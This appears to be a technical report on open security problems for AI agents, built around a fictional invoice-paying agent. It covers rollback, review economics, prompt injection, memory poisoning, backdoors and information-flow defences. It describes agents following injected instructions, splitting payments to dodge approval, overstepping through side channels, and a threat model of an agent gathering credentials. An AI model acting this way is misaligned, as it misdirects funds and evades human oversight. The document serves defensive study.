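# Open technical problems in securing autonomous AI agents: rollback, monitoring and context integrity

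## What agents do and where their security is unfinished

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. With access to a mailbox and a bank account, an agent can pay an invoice as well as answer questions about it. Agents now write and run code, browse the web and process business documents, and their mistakes change things that other people rely on. Three security problems remain unsolved: undoing a sequence of actions that went wrong, monitoring what an agent's actions actually do as well as how they look, and protecting the information the agent acts on from corruption.

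The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the federal guidance on computer security, set out working definitions in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. NIST limited its questions to agents that can affect *external state*, meaning persistent changes outside the agent system, such as a change to a bank balance or a message in another person's inbox. A *trajectory* is the sequence of actions an agent takes.

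*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) describes the change from chatbots to agents as a loss of built-in oversight. A person has to read a chatbot's answer to use it, but an agent may take many actions before anyone looks. The paper is a reply to NIST from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

### The agent loop

A language model only turns text into more text. Everything else falls to the *scaffold*, ordinary software that many developers call a harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, walks through the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same cycle underlies agents in general:

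1. The scaffold assembles the *context*, which is all the text and data the model receives for its next decision. In Codex this includes standing instructions, a list of tools with the arguments each one takes, a description of what the agent may do, some facts about the local machine, and the user's request.
2. The model responds with either a final answer or a *tool call*, a request to run one program or service with particular arguments.
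3. The scaffold runs the tool call.
4. The scaffold appends the result to the context and queries the model again.

The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of making another tool call. It can run hundreds of times for a single request.

Codex sends the whole conversation with every query, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A web page that the agent read on its third tool call is therefore still in the prompt on its fortieth, when the model may be deciding something quite different. Codex also gives each message a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) to indicate how much weight it should carry. The roles influence the model but don't bind it, so hard limits have to come from the software around it, and even those can be incomplete. The Codex sandbox, which restricts file and network access, covers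 only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and tools from outside providers have to enforce their own limits.

Every model has a maximum amount of text it can handle in one query, so when a conversation passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process called *compaction*. Information that has to outlast a conversation goes into *memory*, which can be simple. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers a memory tool that consists of files outside the context, which the model can create, read, update and delete. What the model retrieves from those files enters the context like any other tool result.

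### One invoice, from email to payment

Take a company that gives an agent the job of paying its suppliers. The agent can read the accounts mailbox, consult its own memory, write to the company's ledger, send payments through a bank interface and send email. An invoice arrives from a fictional supplier, Harlow Packaging. A normal run looks like this:

| Step | Tool call | What enters the context | What changes outside the agent |
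|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the email and its PDF | Harlow Packaging, invoice 2291, $4,180 | Nothing of consequence |
| 2 | Look up Harlow in memory | A note from January: account ending 4471 | Nothing |
| 3 | Add the invoice to the ledger | An entry number, status "unpaid" | The ledger has a new entry |
| 4 | Pay $4,180 to the account ending 4471 | A transaction number | Money leaves the company |
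| 5 | Mark the ledger entry as paid | An acknowledgement | The entry shows the transaction number |
| 6 | Email a confirmation to Harlow | An acknowledgement | Harlow has a message saying it has been paid |

The agent then tells the finance clerk that it has paid invoice 2291, and the loop ends.

A commercial product already does the first half of this. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, that agent monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the data, matches the vendor and creates draft purchase documents for a person to review. The imaginary agent also pays the invoices. That difference matters more than anything else in the table, because a clerk can delete a bad draft but may not be able to reverse a payment.

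### Where harm can come from

NIST sorts the risks peculiar to agents into three kinds, according to what has gone wrong with the model or its inputs.

**Adversarial data.** An attacker can tamper with the data a model learns from (data poisoning) or with what it reads while working. The most discussed attack on agents is *prompt injection*, in which a model wrongly follows text in a page, message or tool result as an instruction. For example, a line of white text in an invoice PDF might instruct the agent to send the payment somewhere else. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the AI search company Perplexity's reply to NIST, traces the weakness to agents breaking an old principle that code should be kept separate from data. Secure software follows this principle so that a customer's name typed into a web form cannot run as a database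 command. In an agent, plain text acts as code because it steers which tools the model calls. The invoice's text arrives through the same channel as the company's instructions, and models cannot reliably tell the two apart.

**Planted backdoors.** Someone with access to a model during its development can train it to behave normally until it meets a trigger. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) notes that the trigger could be a phrase, a pattern or an invisible code in an outside document, and that federal agencies receive huge numbers of these documents from contractors and the public. Accounts departments also receive many outside documents. A backdoored invoice agent might pay correctly for a year and then misdirect one payment when it reads a particular reference number. Tests on ordinary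 invoices would not reveal the backdoor.

**Uncompromised models** can cause harm even when nobody has attacked them. Anthropic (2026), in its reply to NIST, describes a user who asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person. The agent deletes every email that fits either description, although the user meant only those that fit both. In another example, an agent without access to email finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Both agents stay within their permissions and pursue the goal the user gave them. NIST also puts *specification gaming* in this group, where a model satisfies the literal wording of its goal but defeats the purpose. For example, an invoice agent told to clear the backlog could split an $8,000 bill into two $4,000 payments to avoid the manager's approval that the company requires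 above $5,000.

Anthropic regards this last kind as the central case for agents that take consequential actions, with good reason. Agents are useful because they find routes the user did not spell out, so a developer cannot simply train the tendency away. Whether a route is resourceful or unwelcome often depends on facts about the company that are missing from the agent's context.

NIST's three kinds leave out ordinary software flaws, which agents also have. Li and colleagues cite an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects models to local files and messaging services. One click let an attacker run code on the victim's machine, and the attack involved no decision by a language model.

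A malicious email, a backdoor in the model and a misread instruction can all make the invoice agent pay the wrong account, so the person running it may not be able to tell the cause from the payment alone. Depending on the cause, the fix is to quarantine the email, switch to a different model or write a better instruction.

### Three problems in one payment

Suppose the agent has sent Harlow's $4,180 to the wrong account. The company can correct its own ledger in a minute, but it cannot correct the bank's. Transfers over the two US instant-payment networks, Real-Time Payments and FedNow, are final and irrevocable, as Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account* warns customers, and there is no guarantee of getting the money back. The Federal Reserve, which runs FedNow, recognises that this can be a challenge for the industry, according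 to Vixio's *Fed Issues Final Rule On FedNow Transfers*. The company also cannot unsend the confirmation in Harlow's inbox. It can ask the recipient for a refund or write to Harlow with a correction, but these offsetting actions, called *compensations*, may fail.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of enterprises in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported losing revenue to agent failures. The paper doesn't break down what the reversals involved, and restoring a file is much easier than recovering a payment. In its request, NIST asks about the current practical use of "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" of unwanted actions.

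Monitoring is hard for a different reason. The bad run makes the same six tool calls as the good one, in the same order. The supplier is known, the amount is typical, and the agent has permission for everything it does. Only the last digits of an account number differ, and suppliers sometimes change banks. An alarm for forbidden commands or odd network traffic would not go off. Hayum and colleagues argue more generally that failures in conventional software tend to leave discrete traces that an investigator can inspect, while a failing agent may produce output that is subtly wrong and hard to distinguish from legitimate work.

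The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, describes an extreme case in which an agent with misaligned goals gradually accumulates data, credentials and influence through individually permitted actions. This is a threat model, not a reported incident, but the split $8,000 payment follows the same pattern on a small scale. Catching either one requires *semantic monitoring*, which means judging what a set of actions amounts to, given the task.

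The agent may have paid the wrong account because of an email it received in March, apparently from Harlow, saying that the company had changed banks and that customers should update their records to an account ending 8830. The agent saved the new number in its memory, as it would for any supplier. When the real Harlow sent an invoice in April, the agent looked up the account, found 8830 and paid it. Nothing in the April email was false, and a scanner checking it for hidden instructions would have been right to let it through. More generally, Anthropic writes that by the time an agent acts on a corrupted memory, the relevant defences "were watching at the wrong moment", because they had cleared the input long before.

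The same result could have followed in April without a fraudster if the agent had misread a digit in a blurry scan and saved the mistake as fact. In both versions, the agent lacks *context integrity*. An agent has this property when it takes instructions only from those entitled to give them, uses data of known origin and keeps its constraints in view. An agent can also lose a constraint without anyone noticing. Suppose the company has told the agent to check with a clerk before paying any account for the first time. If compaction drops that instruction from a long conversation, the agent goes on working without it.

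### How the problems depend on each other

The earlier a problem is caught, the less there is to undo. If a monitor flags the account number between steps 3 and 4, the company only has to delay the payment and phone Harlow. After step 4, it has to try to get the money back from a stranger. In the example, nobody questions anything until 6 May, when Harlow calls to ask why it has received a confirmation but no payment.

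The company now needs a record to work out what happened. The bank statement shows where the money went but not why. To find the cause, someone must be able to see that the agent took the number from a note in its memory, and that the note dated from March and came from an email. Compaction may have replaced the relevant part of the agent's context, and the memory file may hold only the number. Without better evidence, the company might treat the error as a one-off, correct the April payment and carry on, and the May payment would also go to 8830.

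With good evidence, the company can try a *rollback*, which returns the agent to a *checkpoint*, an earlier saved copy of its state. A checkpoint from April already contains the false note, so the restored agent repeats the error. In some products, checkpoints don't cover the memory files, so the note remains whatever date the company picks. A checkpoint from February that does cover them removes the note, but also the agent's knowledge of every payment it has made since. Unless the agent checks each old invoice against the bank or the ledger, it may pay some of them again.

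Wu and colleagues produced this last kind of failure in an invoice workflow built on LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. The user approved one payment, and the framework saved a checkpoint showing it as approved but not yet made. The payment went through, but a server the attacker controlled then withheld the receipt, which stopped the workflow before it could save another checkpoint. On recovery, the agent returned to the saved checkpoint, found an approved invoice with no recorded payment, and paid it again. The checkpoint was accurate when saved, and the restoration worked as designed.

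## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

Before a company decides what an agent may do alone, it has to know which of the agent's mistakes it could undo. It starts by listing every tool the agent can call and labeling each effect. An effect is *reversible* if the company can restore the earlier state, *compensable* if it can offset the effect at an acceptable cost, and *irreversible* if it can do neither. One call often has several effects, so the company gives the call the label of the effect that is hardest to undo.

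### What counts as undoing an action

Research on automated planning has an exact definition: an action is reversible if some sequence of actions restores the state that came before it. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, work with a stricter version. Write a[s] for the state that results from taking action a in state s. The action is *uniformly* reversible over a set of states if one fixed sequence π undoes it in all of them:

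π[a[s]] = s, for every state s in the set where a is possible

Moving an invoice from the inbox to the archive passes this test because moving it back always works. Overwriting Harlow's account number fails because the correct undo depends on the previous number, which someone must have saved.

The definition assumes that the state includes every fact that matters, but a company's records don't include what other people know. If the agent emails Harlow's bank details to the wrong customer and then deletes the message from a shared server, every record may match its earlier state, but the customer has still read the details.

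Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, deal with this by setting three conditions for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its user must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. They sort actions into five classes, which the last column here applies to the invoice agent:

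| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | Look up Harlow in memory |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state | Act, then notify | Edit a private note after saving the old text |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Order stationery that the seller takes back for a fixed fee |
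| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask every time | Send an instant payment that only the recipient can return |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery exists | Never act autonomously | Email a confirmation to Harlow |

In the last two rows, the confirmation email is harder to undo than the payment, because Harlow can't unread it, while a stranger might return the money. But the email is harmless and the payment could cost $4,180. Reversibility is separate from severity, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge, so the list also needs a column for the worst plausible loss. Without one, managers will have to approve courtesy emails. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also considers cost when classifying actions, and counts an action as irreversible if compensation exists but is prohibitively expensive.

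Assigning these labels takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. They labelled about 62% as having no lasting effect and put 115 of the other 203 in R4. When one of the two rated a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more pessimistic. Some of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might observe a change and who could reverse it. A company should record its assumptions on both points next to each label.

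### The same tool can need different labels

Deleting a file is reversible while a backup exists. If the agent then deletes the backup, nobody can reverse either deletion. The agent can use the same tool for both, changing only the file path.

A label therefore has to depend on a call's arguments and on what has already happened. Waghmare and Sufi start each tool in the class of its broadest effect and lower the class only for narrowly defined safe forms. They put unrecognised calls in R4. Checking for dangerous words isn't enough, because a database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data but may call a function that changes it. A company can also lower a label by saving the earlier state first, provided the software confirms the saved copy before the call goes ahead. This works for changes to a private file, but not for payments or disclosures.

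Some commercial tools already check the circumstances of an action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated checker that decides whether the company's coding agent may run a command. If a command could discard unsaved changes to a code repository, the checker receives the repository's current status. It also looks up whether an upload's destination is public or private.

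An action can also stop being reversible, so it would be more accurate to label an edit to a shared file "reversible until someone else edits it". In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a tool edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased both edits in all four versions of the test. A merge that removed only the tool's edit kept the second writer's work, but it had to leave the file unchanged when both edits touched the same line.

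### Looking for a way back before acting

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built software that searches for a recovery path before each call. An expert first writes down, for every tool that changes something, which other action would undo it and under what conditions. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR consults these rules and the current records, works backwards from the latest step, and tries to assemble a complete undo sequence. Each undo step gets a score between 0 and 1:

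- An exact inverse scores w, the expert's confidence in the rule.
- An undo that needs some condition to hold scores w if it holds and 0 otherwise.
- A compensation scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for whatever remains, such as a cancellation fee.
- Using up something irreplaceable, or causing an outside effect such as a sent email, scores 0.

POLAR scores an undo sequence by its lowest-scoring step and refuses the call if that score is below 0.80. Suppose undoing a booking takes an exact inverse with a score of 0.99 and a compensation with w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.10. The compensation scores 0.855, so the call goes through. If the call also sends an email, the score drops to 0. Because the scores are not probabilities, ten steps at 0.855 score the same as one, although ten steps offer more chances for recovery to fail. POLAR also never carries out the undo sequence, so the sequence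 it finds is untested.

The team tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with six mostly small models in three domains (airline, retail and telecom). They compared it with no safeguard and with adaptations of two other safeguards, attempting 150 runs for each combination. POLAR raised the average task reward over no safeguard in 8 of the 18 pairs of model and domain. Four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks. The strongest model's reward on those tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Another model's reward fell from 0.46 to 0.21 in retail, where POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers can legitimately request.

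In a follow-up test, all the undo rules for airline bookings were switched off, so that POLAR refused almost all changes to them. Reward still rose by 0.087 points, against 0.080 with the rules on, so the undo rules may not explain the gains. Weak agents may simply do better at this benchmark when they are prevented from changing bookings. Task reward also doesn't measure prevented harm, and nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless. POLAR does give a reason for each refusal that a person can check, because it names the step that can't be undone.

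### Choices for irreversible actions

A company can forbid an irreversible action, require approval for it, delay it or have the agent prepare it as a draft.

A ban suits any action the job never requires. Anthropic's checker, for example, is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must run the command themselves or leave the automatic mode. Narrow bans often interfere little with the agent's work. Anthropic told NIST that an agent that makes payments doesn't necessarily need to pay arbitrary recipients. If the bank interface had accepted only accounts that a clerk had registered, the payment to 8830 would have failed.

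Requiring approval keeps the action available but lets it run only after a person agrees. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers two versions. One asks a person to confirm the action, and the other hands control to a person who can change the parameters before it runs. A clerk using the second version could correct Harlow's account number.

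Delaying an action leaves time to cancel it before it takes effect. If the agent schedules payments for 5 p.m., the company has the afternoon to stop them, but the delay helps only if someone checks the payments in that time, for example by phoning every supplier whose account number has changed.

An agent can prepare an action as a draft before committing to it, as Microsoft's payables agent does with purchase documents. Coding agents can work the same way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent may edit files inside a project without a check on each edit, because version control lets a developer review the changes afterwards. Reviewing the finished work once usually takes less effort than checking every edit as it happens.

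### When a review pays for itself

Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of its actions wrong and a clerk's review costs $3 per action. If a wrong payment permanently loses $2,000, the expected loss is 0.005 × $2,000 = $10 per payment, so the review looks worthwhile. If a wrong ledger entry costs $20 to repair, the expected loss is $0.10 per entry, and the review costs thirty times what it could save.

This sum assumes that the clerk catches every error. Allowing for the share that reviewers actually catch, a review pays when

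error rate × loss × catch rate > cost of review

The catch rate has to be above 30% for the $2,000 payment. Whether reviewers reach that rate seems to depend heavily on what they are reviewing.

Anthropic had an outside vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replace one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers caught it. At that rate, the $3 payment review saves $1.36. The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to justify making the checker the default, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, but these caveats probably don't fully explain such a low catch rate.

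*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a simulation in which people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, taking roughly eight seconds per prompt, but 12 of 34 allowed the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet. Another group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked fewer excessive actions, mainly because they chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

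The two studies fall on either side of the 30% line. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and excessive actions were common. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many routine ones, so their task was closer to that of a clerk checking payments of which 0.5% are wrong.

Approval prompts can also fail to make an action's consequences clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts. The paper suggests that vendors use the prompt to show how recoverable an action is.

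Labels help by keeping trivial requests away from the reviewer. Modelling in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) suggests that sending more actions to a reviewer who is getting tired can make a system less safe. On that view, reviewing every ledger entry wastes money and also makes the clerk worse at spotting bad payments. Reviewing larger units of work may also help. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, though this may be because plans contain more to object to. A company can measure its own clerk's performance by planting known errors, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends, and put the result into the formula.

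An automated checker can still approve actions that the user didn't authorize. Anthropic found that an earlier version of its checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which its coding agent had overstepped. In most of the misses it examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

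This calculation omits rare disasters. A one-in-100,000 chance of losing $5 million adds $50 to the expected cost of every action, five times the figure for the ordinary wrong payment. A company that has processed a few thousand invoices cannot estimate such a chance from its own records. An average is also a poor guide if one loss would bankrupt the company, and a hard limit on payment size then makes more sense than a calculation.

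### Small error rates over long runs

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has roughly a 60% chance (0.99^50) of completing 50 independent steps without an error. To complete all 50 without an error 99% of the time, it would need about 99.98% reliability per step.

The odds are better if we count only the steps that can't be undone. If only two of the 50 are irreversible, the chance of getting both right is about 98%, and the company can repair errors in the other 48. But an error in a reversible step can cause one in an irreversible step. Saving the false account number in memory was easy to undo, but it led to an irreversible payment. The 60% figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because real steps are rarely independent.

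Showing that an agent is reliable takes many trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1%, that chance drops below 5% at about 3,000 trials, so a company needs about that many clean runs to claim a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If one run fails, it needs about 4,700 runs in total. A clean record over 150 runs supports only a claim that the rate is below 2%. The trials must also resemble the real work, and a new version of the model must be tested from scratch.

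Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that unreliability is a security weakness even without an attacker. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and measures consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability of failures, and the severity of the harm when an agent breaks a constraint. If an airline agent approves only three of five identical refund requests, the paper counts that inconsistency as a security failure because the agent isn't enforcing the airline's policy. The argument is persuasive, since a customer who was refused could just ask again.

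Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Most agents also couldn't tell which tasks they would get wrong, which is a problem for any plan that relies on them to ask for help. Anthropic reports that Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest, but this doesn't show that it asks before making mistakes.

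Researchers at Princeton University distinguish *augmentation*, where a person checks the output before it takes effect, from *automation*, where nobody does. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but too unreliable to work autonomously. They expect autonomous work in critical infrastructure to require a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%, which in their view no agent came close to in March 2026. They consider rollback especially important in automation. Evidence on approval behaviour makes the distinction less clear, however, because a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands leaves the company much closer to automation than its procedures suggest.

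None of these error rates applies to an attack, because the attacker chooses the input. Processing 3,000 ordinary invoices without an error is no evidence that the agent will correctly handle an invoice written to make it fail.

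## Keeping untrusted content from directing the agent

The invoice agent has to read emails from strangers without following instructions in them. Developers can try to make the model ignore instructions in outside text, or they can accept that some attacks will eventually succeed and use ordinary software to block the resulting actions. In tests, determined attackers have defeated nearly every version of the first approach. Software limits hold up much better, but they also stop agents from finishing a lot of legitimate work.

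### Why models confuse data with instructions

Li and colleagues at Perplexity point out that a language model has no separate channel for data, so a warning not to follow instructions in invoices is just more text alongside the invoice. Training can make the model give the warning more weight, but other wording may still outweigh it.

An agent also can't ignore every instruction it finds. If a checkout page asks customers to log in first, the agent should log in. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same sentence may be trustworthy in a website's own menus and suspect in a customer review. The model has to judge who wrote each passage, often from little more than the passage itself.

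### How defences fare when attackers adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, in which users themselves try to get around a model's rules. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, often against a fixed list of known attacks.

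In the new tests, the attacks changed in response to the defence. Software with plenty of computing power tried an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. More than 500 people also tried to beat defences by hand in an online contest.

| Approach | How often adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|
| Word the prompt so that the user's task stands out | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%. RPO: 96% to 98% |
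| Train the model to resist attacks | StruQ: every case tried. Meta SecAlign: 96%. Circuit Breakers: 100% |
| Screen text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%. PIGuard: 71% |
| Run a hidden check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel: every case tried. MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, so their results matter less for agents than the result for Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to ignore instructions in data. Its developers reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated tasks such as banking, messaging and travel booking. Adaptive attacks in the same setting succeeded 96% of the time.

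The percentages come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The attackers also had advantages that a stranger emailing one invoice would lack, such as seeing how confident a detector was. Nasr and colleagues gave them these advantages deliberately, to test whether a defence could be broken at all, regardless of the resources required. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

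A later paper, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested ten defences against a much more limited attacker, a program that learned only how often each attempt succeeded and had six rounds to improve. With an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, success against PIGuard rose from 0% under AgentDojo's standard attack to 28%. Success against another filter, DataFilter, rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard let through only 4.6% of attacks. That is a big improvement on 71%, but an attacker who can send hundreds of emails doesn't need a high success rate.

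Detectors also remove text that the agent needs. When there was no attack, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector reduced the number of tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model that Ma and colleagues tested. The losses are larger on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 open-ended shopping, coding and household tasks, each with at least one helpful instruction from a third party. GPT-4o completed 53% of these tasks with no defence, 10% with PIGuard and none with Protect AI's detector. Neither detector could reliably distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones.

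The risk also depends on how much the user's request leaves open. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into three kinds: those that specify everything, those that name an action but leave details such as the payee to a document, and those that leave even the choice of action to outside content, such as "do everything on my to-do list". With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the standard attack succeeded on 87.5% of the to-do-list kind, against 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two. When the agent is supposed to take its tasks from outside content, a hostile entry can pass for ordinary data. The invoice agent falls into the second category, since the user asks it to pay an invoice and leaves the details to the document.

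Newer models make fixed tests even less informative. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time without any defence, so any defence tested on that model looks excellent. Li, Wen and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models on the standard attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) supports that suspicion with results from a recent model, against which no attacks succeeded on a selection of existing test cases but 17.5% of attacks succeeded on newly generated ones.

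### Tracking where each value came from

*Information-flow control* starts from the assumption that outside text may fool the model. The scaffold tracks where every value came from and refuses to use untrusted values for sensitive purposes. The idea dates from the 1970s and works in three steps:

1. The scaffold labels each value by its source when it arrives. The clerk's request counts as trusted. Anything from the accounts mailbox gets the label "untrusted email", whatever it says.
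2. When the agent computes a new value, the scaffold gives it the labels of everything that went into it.
3. Before each tool call, the scaffold compares the labels on the arguments with a written policy and refuses the call if they don't comply.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, treat labels as sets, which makes the second step a simple union. Write L(x) for the set of untrusted sources behind a value x, so that a trusted value has the empty set. If the agent computes y from the values x₁ to xₙ, then

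L(y) = L(x₁) ∪ L(x₂) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ)

A call to a language model counts as a computation, so a summary of an email is as untrusted as the email. Labels can also mark confidential data, and the same steps then stop the agent from sending it to outsiders.

Suppose the company keeps its suppliers' bank details in a register that only clerks can edit. An email that appears to come from Harlow arrives with the April invoice attached, and it gives a new account ending 8830. The agent reads the email and tries to pay. The scaffold checks the arguments:

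| Argument | Value | Label | Payment policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Ending 8830 | Untrusted email | No untrusted sources allowed | Refused |
| Amount | $4,180 | Untrusted email | May come from an email, up to $5,000 | Allowed |

The payment doesn't go out, even though nobody has recognised the fraud. The scaffold doesn't check the email's wording, so rewriting it doesn't help the attacker. A payment to the account in the register, ending 4471, would have gone through.

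The second step causes a problem in the ordinary agent loop, where the email goes into the model's context and everything the model writes afterwards depends partly on it. Every later tool call would carry the label "untrusted email", so the agent couldn't pay anyone. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the *dual-LLM pattern* to avoid this. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools and can only return values. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools without reading the text or seeing the values, which it refers to by name, for example "the account number in the email".

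### When the new account is genuine

Even if Harlow really has changed banks, the scaffold still blocks the payment. The new account number gets the same label as before, because the label shows only where a value came from, not whether it is true. To pay Harlow, the company needs someone or something with the authority to upgrade the label, a step researchers call *endorsement*.

Here it could be a clerk who phones Harlow on the number in the register, not the one in the email, confirms the change and enters the new account. When the agent next looks up Harlow, it gets 8830 from a trusted source and the payment goes through. The account number is now trusted because the clerk checked it, but the email is no more trustworthy than before.

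Software can upgrade labels in narrow cases. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses *typed releases*, in which trusted code checks a value and approves it for one specific field. For example, a coding agent might take a file path from an error log. Once trusted code has confirmed that the path is valid and within the permitted folders, the agent can use it to choose which file to edit, but not which tool to run. For invoices, code could accept an account number from an email if it matched one in the register, but it couldn't do this for a new account because there would be nothing to match.

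Another method restricts what the quarantined model can return, for example to a date or a yes-or-no answer. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) record the type of each value in its label, so that a policy can endorse harmless types. The restriction keeps hidden instructions out of the privileged model's context, but the answer can still be false. If the agent asks whether the sender is really Harlow and accepts a "yes" based on the email's text, a false answer can misdirect the payment.

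Attackers will then target whoever can upgrade labels. If the agent's own model can do it, an attacker only has to manipulate the model into doing it. If a clerk can do it with one click, security depends on whether she makes the phone call, and the low catch rates in approval studies suggest that many clerks wouldn't. Garby and colleagues make endorsement an explicit command in the agent's program, so an auditor can find every place where a label changes. They also prove that endorsing a value's origin doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

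### Three designs and what they cost

**CaMeL** (Debenedetti et al., 2025) extends the dual-LLM pattern. The privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks the origin of every value and checks policies before each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only alter the value of a variable, and the policies limit where that value can go.

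Writing the program first makes CaMeL inflexible. The model has to know what each tool's output will look like before it sees any, so *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add this information to every tool description, a modest one-time job. Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds are a bigger problem. On AgentDyn, CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models reported. No attacks succeeded either, but that is weak evidence of security when the agent completes no tasks. CaMeL was also much slower than prompts and filters in *ToolFence* (2026).

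CaMeL does better on more predictable tasks. Ma and colleagues found it the most effective of their ten defences overall, although it reduced completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence on four of their five models. On the newly generated cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against CaMeL and 7.5% of the time against PromptArmor, a filter, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of tasks, compared with 90% for PromptArmor. These percentages are consistent with a test of 40 cases, in which 2.5% would be a single attack.

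Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL completes half as many AgentDojo banking tasks when its policy checks are on, so its scores are hard to interpret without knowing whether the checks were used. They also found two ways that secrets can leak without CaMeL tracking them. CaMeL updates labels only on the branch of a program that runs, although skipping a branch can reveal information too. It also doesn't track what an outside observer could learn from repeated failures and retries.

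FIDES, a Microsoft system described by Costa and colleagues, keeps the ordinary agent loop. It hides a tool result from the planning model only if the result would add a restrictive label to the context. If the planner needs information from the hidden text, it queries a quarantined model. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. With policy checks on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, the extra machinery lowered performance by 6.3% relative to the basic agent, and practical attacks got through.

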